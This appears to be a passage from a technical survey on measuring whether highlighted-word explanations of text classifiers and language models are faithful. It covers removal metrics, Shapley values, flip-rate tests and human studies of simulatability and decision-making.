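| Scores for superb, wonderful, fun | 0.02, 0, 0.10 | 0.21, 0.19, 0.10 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0 | 0.024 |
| Top two words | fun, superb | superb, wonderful |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Leave-one-out does better on infidelity and sufficiency, while the Shapley values do better on comprehensiveness. All of the calculations are correct. The leave-one-out scores correctly predict the effect of removing one word, and the Shapley values correctly assign credit to two words that provide redundant evidence.

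The conflict is sharper in the four-feature example that Shanklin and colleagues use for their proof. The explanation with a perfect infidelity of zero has a sufficiency of 0.95 and a comprehensiveness of 0.70, both worse than those of the two competing explanations.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists another criterion, which checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for a baseline. The Shapley values add up to 0.50, exactly the rise from 0.45 to 0.95, while the leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.12. But Shapley values pass this test by construction. Giving 0.21 to "fun" and 0.10 to "superb" would also pass, because the total would be the same, but it would misstate the effect of both words.

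### Justifying the choice of criterion

Shanklin and colleagues argue that we should expect such conflicts, because a list of words or scores can be read as more than one claim about the classifier. On this view, the criteria test different claims, so it is a mistake to look for a single correct measure of faithfulness. High diagnosticity isn't enough to decide which criterion to use either, since a test can be very good at checking a claim that nobody needs to check.

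They say the reasons for choosing can come from the form of the explanation and what it is meant to explain, the rules that govern it, and the purpose it serves. Their example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to give the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and using a form of Shapley values to divide the difference in scores among the factors.

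All three sources support using a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and applicants need to know where they fell short. One of the regulator's examples also compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration used a much stronger applicant, at the favorable 75th percentile on every factor.

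The reasons conflict when factors act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points only when both are present, while late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the figure for credit use was wrong, an applicant reading the notice would have no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues don't replace the Shapley ranking, because scoring each factor separately fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger the same penalty.

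Their account convincingly explains why the criteria conflict, but it gives a developer some room to pick whichever criterion makes a system look good. An evaluator can limit this by writing down what readers are supposed to learn from the highlights, and choosing the criterion, before seeing any scores. Reporting results on the other criteria as well takes little extra work.

### Sufficiency and learning from rationales

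Researchers also calculate sufficiency for human rationales. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether rationales with good sufficiency scores are useful for training. They used four small language models and six datasets, including SST, HateXplain and e-SNLI, some in several versions, for a total of 14 tasks. For each task, they measured whether a model could learn to find the tokens that people marked, and whether training its attention to match those marks improved its label predictions.

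Attention training raised the average label F1 in 6 to 8 of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. The largest benefit discussed in the paper was for BERT in recognizing arguments on topics it had not seen in training, where F1 rose by 14%. Sufficiency did not reliably predict where the marks would help. For BERT, tasks with better sufficiency tended to gain more (a correlation of −0.49), but with only six data points this could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The correlations for the other models were weak or absent, and sufficiency was unrelated to how well models learned to find the marks.

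Kamp and colleagues then looked at individual texts and found that, overall, models did better on the tenth with the worst sufficiency than on the tenth with the best. For BERT, on the task where attention training helped most, the gap in accuracy after that training was 62 percentage points.

Part of this pattern comes from how they calculated sufficiency. They used the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER uses that of the predicted label. With two labels, a text that the classifier gets wrong starts with a probability below 0.50 for the correct label, so its sufficiency can't exceed 0.50. A text that the classifier gets right can start at 0.95 and fall much further. The texts with the worst sufficiency will therefore mostly be ones that the classifier labels correctly, however good the marks are.

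Kamp and colleagues propose renaming sufficiency "contextual impact", because it reflects what the unmarked words add to or take away from the prediction. The name fits the ten-token review, where the unmarked word "drags" made the sufficiency of "acting is superb" negative.

Sufficiency measures how a finished classifier responds to the marked words alone, so its weak link with learning doesn't count against it as a test of that classifier. Training on the marks changes the classifier, and Herrewijnen and colleagues found that random tokens often bring similar gains. A good sufficiency score is therefore a poor reason to choose one set of human marks over another for training.

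## Evaluating language models that are asked to highlight their evidence

A language model can classify text from a description of the task, without being trained on labeled examples. The same prompt can ask the model to copy out the words that support its label, which researchers call a self-explanation. The copied words are a hard selection, so an evaluator can compare them with human marks like any other rationale. But the model generates the list as it does any other text, and nothing ensures that the list matches what determined the label. Llama 3, for example, often left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied to the film.

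### Asking for the words

The prompt can ask the model to list the important words before or after it gives the label. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) tried both orders in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, using ChatGPT on 100 film-review sentences from SST. Accuracy was 92% when the model gave only a label, 83% when it gave a label and then a few important words, and 80% when the words came first. The two orders differed by only three correct labels, which is too few to show which order is more accurate.

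The fall from 92% to 83% is more surprising. A list can't influence a label that comes before it, so the longer prompt must have changed the predictions. Huang and colleagues conclude that each prompt in effect creates a different model. A removal test should therefore use the same prompt for the full and the shortened text, even if the evaluator ignores the list produced for the shortened text.

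The wording of the request also matters. The prompt for important words had ChatGPT rank them "from the most positive sentiment to the least positive", which is the wrong order for a negative review. It is better to ask for the words that most influenced the label, up to a set number, with the most important first.

Worked examples in the prompt are risky because the model's importance scores then partly reflect the opinions of whoever wrote the prompt. When Huang and colleagues included examples with scores they had made up, ChatGPT reused those scores in a new sentence, giving "great" 0.825 and "the" 0.033.

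### Matching the list to the text

Suppose a model labels "The plot drags but the acting is superb throughout ." positive and lists "superb", "acting" and "excellent" as its evidence. "Excellent" isn't in the review. If the evaluator counts it as a wrong token, precision and recall against the human rationale "acting is superb" are both 2/3, and token F1 is 0.67. If the evaluator drops it, precision rises to 1 and token F1 to 0.80.

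Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, exclude any list of evidence words that contains a word that isn't in the input. They treat such a list as a failure to follow instructions, not as evidence about faithfulness. This is reasonable in a study of faithfulness, but it makes a model that often invents words look better than it is, so evaluators should report how many lists they excluded.

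Some mismatches are only differences in form, such as "Superb" for "superb" or "act" for "acting". Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, matched words both exactly and after lowercasing them and removing punctuation and grammatical endings. When the prompt asked for copied words, the better default is to require an exact match apart from capitals and punctuation.

Repeated words are harder to handle because if the model lists "the", the word could refer to either the first or the fifth token of the review. In a removal test, the evaluator can redact every occurrence, since any remaining copy could still support the label. Comparison with human marks requires the word's position, which the model can give if the text is numbered. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, numbered the sentences of classroom transcripts and asked nine language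 models for the numbers of the ten most influential. They retried up to ten times when an answer was malformed, but some answers were still too short. For short texts, an evaluator can number the words and ask for both the number and the word to detect miscounting.

ChatGPT also sometimes refused to classify sentences with missing words, so Huang and colleagues told it to do its best even if a sentence made no sense. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) instead let the model answer "unknown". Allowing "unknown" is usually better, because a forced guess may hide that the model has lost its evidence.

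Madsen and colleagues discarded cases where the model refused to give an explanation. If a model refuses for 20 of 100 texts and passes the test on 40 of the other 80, its score is 50% if the refusals are excluded and 40% if they count as failures. Both figures are worth reporting.

A language model can also give different labels or lists for the same prompt. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduces this variation but may not eliminate it. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, ran their experiments with three random seeds, while Madsen and colleagues ran each prompt once. It is better to run each text several times and score each list separately, because merging the lists would produce a rationale that the model never gave.

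### Removal tests without probabilities

Computing comprehensiveness and sufficiency requires the probability of the predicted label. Evaluators can get it from a model they run themselves, but some commercial services don't reveal it. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute. Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave round numbers that often stayed the same after a single word was removed. This happened for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT explained before predicting and 54.5% when it predicted first.

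In one example, ChatGPT gave a score of 0.90 to "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." Removing "greatest" lowered the score only to 0.80. The score was still 0.80 when only "One of the, movies." remained, and it dropped to 0.50 when "One" was removed next.

Counting label changes avoids stated confidence altogether. If $f(x_i)$ is the label for text $i$ and $f(\tilde{x}_i)$ is the label after the evaluator redacts the listed words, the rate of change over $N$ texts is

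$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde{x}_i) \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. Madsen and colleagues replace each listed word with a visible placeholder, which keeps the sentence's structure, and tell the model that the text may contain redactions. They ask for the new label in a fresh session. In the old one, the model could still read the full text and its earlier answer.

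Interpreting the flip rate requires two comparisons, because labels can change by chance and any redaction damages the text. The following figures for 200 texts are invented.

| What the evaluator does before asking again | Labels that change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 (3%) |
| Redacts random words, as many as the model listed | 16 (8%) |
| Redacts the listed words | 60 (30%) |

Redacting the words the model listed changed the label 22 percentage points more often than redacting random words did. The random words should be similar to the listed words in number and type, since redacting "the" and "but" damages the text less than redacting nouns and adjectives. Answers of "unknown" should have a separate column from switches to another label, because losing the evidence for one label is different from finding evidence for another.

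Keeping only the listed words is less informative without probabilities. Almost any language model will label the single word "superb" positive, whether or not that word influenced its label for the whole review.

### Early results

Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's word lists with LIME and occlusion. They calculated comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better) from ChatGPT's stated confidence, and counted label changes.

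| Order and method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Labels changed by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words first: ChatGPT's list | 0.10 | 0.27 | 34% |
| Words first: LIME | 0.17 | 0.28 | 40% |
| Words first: occlusion | 0.16 | 0.34 | 29% |
| Label first: ChatGPT's list | 0.11 | 0.25 | 31% |
| Label first: LIME | 0.18 | 0.26 | 31% |
| Label first: occlusion | 0.11 | 0.29 | 17% |

No method was best on every measure. ChatGPT produced its list along with the prediction, with almost no extra computation, whereas LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences and about 20 minutes for each explanation. Huang and colleagues describe ChatGPT's self-explanations as on a par with the older methods, but warn that the tests may have been too weak to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The table also has no random baseline, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT's explanations or LIME's scored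 much better than randomly chosen words would have.

Madsen and colleagues tested five open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four tasks, with test sets ranging from 277 pairs of texts for RTE, an inference dataset, to 25,000 IMDb reviews. They asked each model for the words it needed to determine the label. An explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the text after they redacted those words.

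The results depended heavily on the model and the task. The largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, gave faithful word lists only for RTE and for simple questions about where someone is. Mistral, with 7 billion, was far better than the others at naming the words behind its sentiment labels. Rewording the prompt made little difference for the largest Llama.

Two of the paper's examples show why a pass or a failure needs interpreting. In one, Llama 2 listed "awful" and "worst" as its evidence that a review of a film about Ned Kelly was negative. It still answered "negative" after those words were redacted, which counts as a failure. But the reviewer also complained that the Australian story seemed to be set in America and that Kelly had an Irish accent. The model may have relied on the two words at first, then found enough evidence in these complaints after the redaction.

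The other example asked whether a news item implied that Hotmail had raised its storage to 250MB. Llama 2 listed "Hotmail" and "250MB", but also the names of three rival companies that were irrelevant to the question. The list still passed because the model answered "unknown" after the redaction. The test doesn't penalize unnecessary words, which is another reason to limit the length of the list.

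*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) covers three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The words the models extracted to explain their decisions correlated well with human judgments but did not always describe those decisions fully and accurately.

### Agreement with human highlights

Brandl and Eberle first posted their comparison in 2024 and have since revised it to include newer models. The revised version tests Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the agreement (kappa) between the models' highlights and the combined human highlights.

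| Task | Average tokens per text | Kappa across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film-review sentences | 21 | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Forced labor: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Forced labor: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Forced labor: abusive working and living conditions | 945 | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Forced labor: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
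| Whether Wikipedia extracts support a claim about climate | 200 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

The forced-labor texts are news articles. Overtime and violence have telltale words such as "hours" and "sexual", while evidence that an employer abused someone's vulnerability can be spread through a story. Length alone can't explain the differences, because agreement was also low on the much shorter climate texts. Pairs of human annotators had an average kappa of only 0.36 on those texts, so a model's 0.24 on that task is closer to human performance than it looks.

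Brandl and Eberle also masked the highlighted tokens and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer relative to the alternative. They report that the models' highlights identified influential tokens better than layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that traces an output back through the network.

That comparison favors the highlights. A highlight doesn't rank its tokens, so Brandl and Eberle tested the tokens and masked those with the largest measured effect first. This ordering, which uses the outcome of the test itself, produced the steepest falls in probability. Masking the same highlights in random order had a weaker effect. LRP was tested with its own ranking, which gave high scores to formatting tokens that no person would highlight, such as the marker that opens the input. A fairer test would rank only the tokens of the article or review and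 have the language model rank the tokens it highlights.

The comparison between human and model highlights is fairer because both received the same help. In that comparison, the models' highlights were at least as faithful as people's, especially for the first 10% of tokens masked.

Brandl and Eberle, like Madsen and colleagues, kept only texts that the model had labeled correctly. Their results therefore don't cover wrong predictions, which are often the ones people most want explained.

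### Training a model to name influential words

Doi and colleagues tested whether training makes word lists more faithful. They used two sizes of Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2. They redacted each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected the model's own label, then trained the model to name that word. The table shows the share of texts whose label changed when the evaluator redacted the word the model named.

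| Dataset | 7 billion parameters, before → after | 13 billion parameters, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140 (sentiment) | 12.0% → 30.0% | 14.0% → 25.5% |
| SNLI (inference) | 19.9% → 45.7% | 17.7% → 29.9% |
| AG News (news topics) | 24.8% → 19.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |

The starting figures are low partly because redacting one word often can't change the label. On 1,000 Sentiment140 texts, redacting the word with the largest measured effect changed the label 34.2% of the time for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger. Redacting the word that each untrained model named changed it 12.4% and 13.4% of the time, or about 36% and 44% of those maximums. Any flip rate is easier to interpret next to such a maximum.

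Training improved five of the six results. Learning to name influential words also helped the models rewrite texts so that their own labels changed, which suggests that they had learned more than a format. Alternatively, the trained models may have changed their labels more readily when any word was missing. Redacting random words before and after training would distinguish the two explanations.

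### Language-model rankings and SHAP

Bueno and colleagues compared language models' sentence rankings with SHAP rankings on 1,230 transcript segments from elementary mathematics lessons. The task was to rate the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. They fine-tuned eight smaller models, including BERT, and used SHAP to rank the sentences for each model. Nine language models, from Llama 3.1, Mistral, Mixtral and Qwen3, rated the segments from a prompt and listed ten influential sentences.

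The researchers then removed the ten sentences one at a time and had the same model rate the segment again. For six models, they also removed random sentences of matching length. The table converts their averages into the total fall in rating after ten removals. The last column divides the difference between the falls from ranked and random removal by the standard deviation of each model's ratings.

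| Model and source of the ranking | Fall, ranked sentences | Fall, random sentences | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large, SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| ALBERT base, SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa V3 large, SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B, own list | 0.39 | −0.04 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own list | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Small, own list | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

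Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' own lists. Relative to how much each model's ratings varied, SHAP did better for all three fine-tuned models than the lists did for any of the three language models. The raw falls in ratings don't clearly support the conclusion, since the largest came from Qwen3's own list, but Qwen3's ratings also varied almost three times as much as BERT's and seven times as much as DeBERTa's.

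On average, SHAP and the language models had only one or two of their ten selected sentences in common. Removing the language models' selections from the fine-tuned models' input changed the ratings much less than removing SHAP's. Removing SHAP's top sentence often made the language models' ratings jump immediately.

The design nevertheless puts the language models at a disadvantage. The ranking prompt attributed the rating to an expert, although a model had produced it, so the language models were explaining a judgment presented as somebody else's. Averaging signed changes also lets rises and falls cancel out. If a model lists examples of poor feedback to explain a low rating, removing them should raise the rating, but the average would count that success as a failure.

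A more basic limitation is that none of the models rated lessons well. Always guessing the median rating gave an average error of 0.96 points, which matched the best fine-tuned model and was lower than the best language model's 1.02. The comparison would be worth repeating on a task that the models can do, with SHAP and the lists explaining the same model.

### Rewriting the text

A model can also explain a label by editing the text until the label changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to do this with as few changes as possible, using texts from the ERASER versions of Movie Reviews and e-SNLI. Each model then classified its own edited text. The table shows how often the edit changed the label, averaged over three prompting methods.

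| Family and dataset | Smallest model (1 or 1.5 billion parameters) | Largest model (70 or 72 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Movie Reviews | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5, Movie Reviews | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3, e-SNLI | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5, e-SNLI | 51.4% | 93.6% |

Each doubling in model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made more of their changes inside the human-marked evidence, but the share was only 50% to 59% even for the largest.

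One of the prompts asked the model to list the words that caused the label, then allowed it to change only those words. Edits made this way usually matched human marks better. The effect on faithfulness was mixed, although Kalyvas and colleagues say that the list lowered it. Compared with the basic prompt, the flip rate rose in 11 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but fell for the three largest Qwen models on both datasets. The average hardly changed (63% against 62%).

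High flip rates here are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem, because an edit can add new evidence. A classifier that had relied on Spielberg's name could still change its label if the edit turned "superb" into "dreadful". The test only shows that a model can write a text it will label differently. Redacting words adds no new evidence, so it tests more directly whether the original words mattered.

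None of these studies tested word highlights from the strongest models of late 2026. The largest model whose highlights they tested was Qwen3 235B, and it highlighted whole sentences. Rewriting improved with model size, so it is plausible that stronger models also choose better highlights, but an evaluator would have to test that for each model.

### Whether deletion tests suit language models

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper without experiments, that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. They give three reasons, each challenging an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified as underlying such tests.

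Language models can give different labels for the same prompt, so a label that changes after a redaction may have changed by chance. Deletion tests should therefore not rely on single runs. Repeated runs on the unedited text show how often labels change anyway, and a flip rate of 30% after redaction would still be informative if the background rate were 3%.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that models are sensitive to trivial changes in a prompt, and that even removing a comma can alter the output. A redaction might therefore change the label by disturbing the format rather than by removing evidence. Random redactions of the same size and style disturb the format in much the same way, so the evaluator can measure their effect and subtract it. If they change the label nearly as often as redacting the listed words does, the test can't show that the listed words are the evidence for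 the label.

Their remaining reason, which is the hardest to answer, is that a language model may ignore the text and rely on what it already knows, still predicting a sentiment after every emotional word has been deleted. It may also refuse to answer, or respond to accidental patterns in an artificial text. Deletion can also have little effect on a strong model. In Patil's check on AG News, removing the words that most supported a label in a simple linear classifier left DeepSeek-R1 with an accuracy of 84.8%, compared with 85.4% after random removal.

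The position paper concedes that an unchanged label can itself be evidence of unfaithfulness, since the model highlighted words it didn't need. That inference is sound only if nothing else in the text supports the label, and in the Ned Kelly review something else did. Redacting the whole text helps to show why the label didn't change. If the model still gives the same label, the label may be its default answer. If it answers "unknown", it needed something in the text, and the evaluator can redact further passages to find out what.

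Deletion therefore gives stronger evidence when the label changes than when it stays the same. If redacting the listed words changes the label far more often than redacting random words, the model's answers depended on the listed words, regardless of how it chose them. Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so evidence of usefulness can't replace a test of faithfulness.

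## Asking people to judge and use the evidence

An evaluator can compute all the scores described so far without showing a highlight to anyone who would use it. A study with people can also test whether the highlighted words are good evidence for the label, whether they help a person predict what the classifier will do, and whether they help a person make a better decision. These three results can differ, as they would for a highlight on Spielberg's name.

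### Lawyers' judgments of extracted rationales

Namazov and colleagues asked whether rationales were good evidence in their study of the European Court of Human Rights. They built a new dataset because earlier ones had mislabeled many cases as non-violations, including applications that the Court had declined to consider. In one, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labeled as non-violations really were. The classifier used LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text, and reached a label F1 of 0.77.

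They extracted rationales with two methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC, an earlier method by Brinner and Zarrieß, adjusts a mask for each text until the selected tokens preserve the prediction and the rest do not. ISR scores tokens in seven ways, including LIME, attention and random scores, and keeps the selection whose removal changes the prediction most. The table gives removal scores divided by the null difference, with sufficiency reversed so that lower is better.

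| Method | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness | Label F1 from the rationale alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Attention | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| ISR | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MaRC | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

MaRC did best on both removal tests, but it optimizes almost the same quantities that those tests measure. ISR also chooses its tokens with a removal test, which helps explain its good comprehensiveness. Its sufficiency was hardly better than that of random tokens. When the team removed equal shares of tokens and retrained the classifier (ROAR), ISR did better than MaRC, and plain attention did best.

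The lawyers worked on ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. One lawyer marked the evidence after reading only the facts and knowing the outcome. A second lawyer judged the rationales without seeing anything else from the case, and found that seven of MaRC's ten sets of rationales, and nine of ISR's, neither supported a violation nor were sufficient to deduce one.

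That order matches the normalized scores and conflicts with ROAR, but a difference of two cases is too small to show which test is right. With samples this small, MaRC could plausibly meet at least one of the lawyer's criteria in anywhere from 7% to 65% of cases, and ISR in anywhere from under 1% to 45%.

Many of MaRC's extracts were fragments such as "stated that, based", while the first lawyer had marked whole paragraphs or long passages. The lawyer's extracts came to 3,959 tokens and MaRC's to 5,183. MaRC's extracts were in lower case, with stray markers in place of some characters, while the lawyer's had normal formatting. The second lawyer could therefore probably tell them apart, and may have rejected some extracts because they were unreadable rather than because the classifier had relied on the wrong facts.

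An earlier round on five other cases suggests that the extracts had problems besides legibility. The legal experts could read the surrounding text in that round, but they found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 extracts and 8 of ISR's 170 gave any support to the outcome. Incomplete extracts counted as unsupportive in that round too. Expanding every fragment to its full sentence, in the original formatting, would test more fairly whether the classifier had found the relevant facts.

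### Language models as judges

Expert judgments are expensive. The study cost thousands of euros, and each expert in the pilot spent about an hour per decision. Namazov and colleagues therefore tested, on all 30 sets of rationales, whether three language models could replace the second lawyer. The table gives each model's agreement with the lawyer (kappa), first with instructions only and then with four of the lawyer's other judgments as examples.

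| Model | Sufficient? Instructions only | Sufficient? With examples | Supportive? Instructions only | Supportive? With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral (8×7B) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

Even the best result, 0.40, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. When the examples included a polished version of the lawyer's comments, Mixtral and Gemma had a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency but only about 0.2 with the lawyer. Agreement between two models therefore can't replace checking them against an expert. All three models are also old by late 2026 standards.

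### Whether highlights help people predict the classifier

A classifier is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. In forward simulation, people study some predictions and then predict the classifier's labels for other texts. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text and the classifier's label for it, then predict its label for an edited version. Both tasks have a correct answer that depends on the classifier, unlike a judgment of whether the evidence looks good.

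Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both tasks with 32 trained undergraduates and included several controls that earlier studies had lacked. The explained examples were separate from the test examples, so an explanation couldn't give away the answer. The students first made predictions without explanations, to provide a baseline. They had to answer every question, and they couldn't succeed by judging the reviews themselves because half of the classifier's predictions were wrong.

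On film reviews, the students averaged 62.7% accuracy before they saw explanations. LIME explanations raised this by 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 9.6 points. None of the five kinds of explanation had a clear effect on text, though LIME helped with data in tables. The students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them in counterfactual simulation.

That is a reason to be cautious about studies that only collect ratings. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare highlighted words with written explanations of why a classifier had called a review fake. The written explanations did better on understandability and support for decisions, among other qualities. These results show what people prefer to read, but a preferred explanation may still leave them unable to predict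 the classifier's output.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 participants guessed whether a classifier had labeled a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to reduce the classifier's confidence without changing the experience it described. Highlights were visible during 20 practice reviews but not during 10 test reviews. The results for a BERT classifier were as follows.

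| Help during practice | Correct guesses | Test reviews whose label people flipped | Average fall in confidence on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Weights of a linear imitation, as highlights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same, plus a list of its strongest words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

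No kind of help clearly improved people's guesses, but results on the editing task differed between methods. Integrated gradients helped people flip labels, but only while the highlights were visible. What helped most was a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT, together with a list of 40 words that it associated with genuine or fake reviews in general. Unlike a highlight, which explains one prediction, such a list describes a pattern that people can apply to the next review.

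### Using a model as the student

Training people takes time, so Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, replaced them with a second model. A student model learns to imitate a teacher, the classifier whose predictions need explaining. One version of the student learns from the teacher's labels alone, and another also receives the highlighted tokens during training. The value of the highlights is the resulting gain in agreement on new texts:

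$$\text{gain} = A(S_{\text{with}}, T) - A(S_{\text{without}}, T), \qquad A(S, T) = P\big(S(x) = T(x)\big)$$

Here $A(S,T)$ is the probability that student $S$ and teacher $T$ give the same label to a new text $x$. The student never receives highlights for the test texts, so highlights that merely encode the teacher's label can't produce a high score by themselves. The researchers included such a code as a control, highlighting the first tenth of the text for positive predictions and the second tenth for negative ones. The teacher in the next table is a BERT classifier of film reviews, and the figures are percentages of agreement with it.

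| Highlights used in training | BERT student, 2,000 reviews | Recurrent student, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 85.1 |
| Random tokens | 92.4 | 86.4 |
| Code for the label | 88.3 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 87.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 95.2 | 88.3 |

The BERT student learned by matching its attention to the highlights, which might favor attention-based explanations. But these explanations also helped the recurrent student most, although it had no attention mechanism and learned to predict the highlights as a second task. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency of all the methods in the experiment but did not help the BERT student. Across students and tasks, the rank correlation between how much a method helped the student and its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores averaged only 0.39.

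However, a high gain doesn't establish faithfulness. The teacher labeled 93.5% of the reviews correctly, so a student that gets better at judging sentiment will also agree with it more often. Highlighting words of praise could therefore help the student even if the teacher had relied on actors' names. Measuring the gain separately on reviews that the teacher labels wrongly would make this problem easier to detect.

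Pruthi and colleagues also tried the task with 30 crowdworkers, who saw 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the teacher's labels for 20 reviews without them. Accuracy was 68% for those shown LIME highlights, 69% for those shown attention highlights and 75% for those shown random ones. With only ten people per group, these differences were not significant.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared highlights with explanations that language models write themselves. Their readers were also models, not people. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, first without and then with an explanation of the model's first answer. The researchers put attributions into words with templates such as "The most important token for the model's prediction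 is 'Arthur'". The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | GPT-5-mini as reader, average for three models | DeepSeek-R1 as reader, Llama 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| Most important token | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Most important sentence | 13.8 | 3.9 |
| That sentence and its top token | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.5 | 1.6 |
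| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 | 17.9 |

A single word didn't help either reader, and three words hardly helped. The larger gains from a quoted sentence or a chain of reasoning are harder to interpret, because the prompt printed in the paper's appendix doesn't include the passage. If the reader didn't see the passage, these explanations would give it facts that could help it answer the second question, even if they revealed nothing about the model. A randomly chosen sentence raised GPT-5-mini's score for Llama by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most important sentence.

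Reasoning written by one model also helped the reader predict the others. Qwen's reasoning raised the score by 22.3 points for predicting Qwen itself and by 22.8 for predicting Llama. Hong and Roth accept that most of the benefit came from information about the task. When they trained student models as Pruthi and colleagues did, the gain from highlighted sentences disappeared, but step-by-step reasoning still added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. Whether people would benefit in the same way is untested.

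### Whether highlights improve decisions

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to detect fake hotel reviews with help from a linear classifier that was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews.

| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
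| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights shown without the classifier's label improved participants' accuracy only slightly. Adding highlights to the label improved accuracy a good deal, but this seems to be mostly because participants followed the classifier more often. They accepted its label 78.7% of the time with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones, and even random highlights significantly increased trust over the label alone. Since the classifier was much better than the participants at this task, anything that made them trust it more would have raised their accuracy.

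The same persuasion does harm when the classifier is wrong. In a study reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 208 people fact-checked claims with an AI system's help. They followed incorrect advice 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1% with an explanation of the system's uncertainty. Participants found the source documents useful more often than anything else they saw, and 64% opened both documents for every claim.

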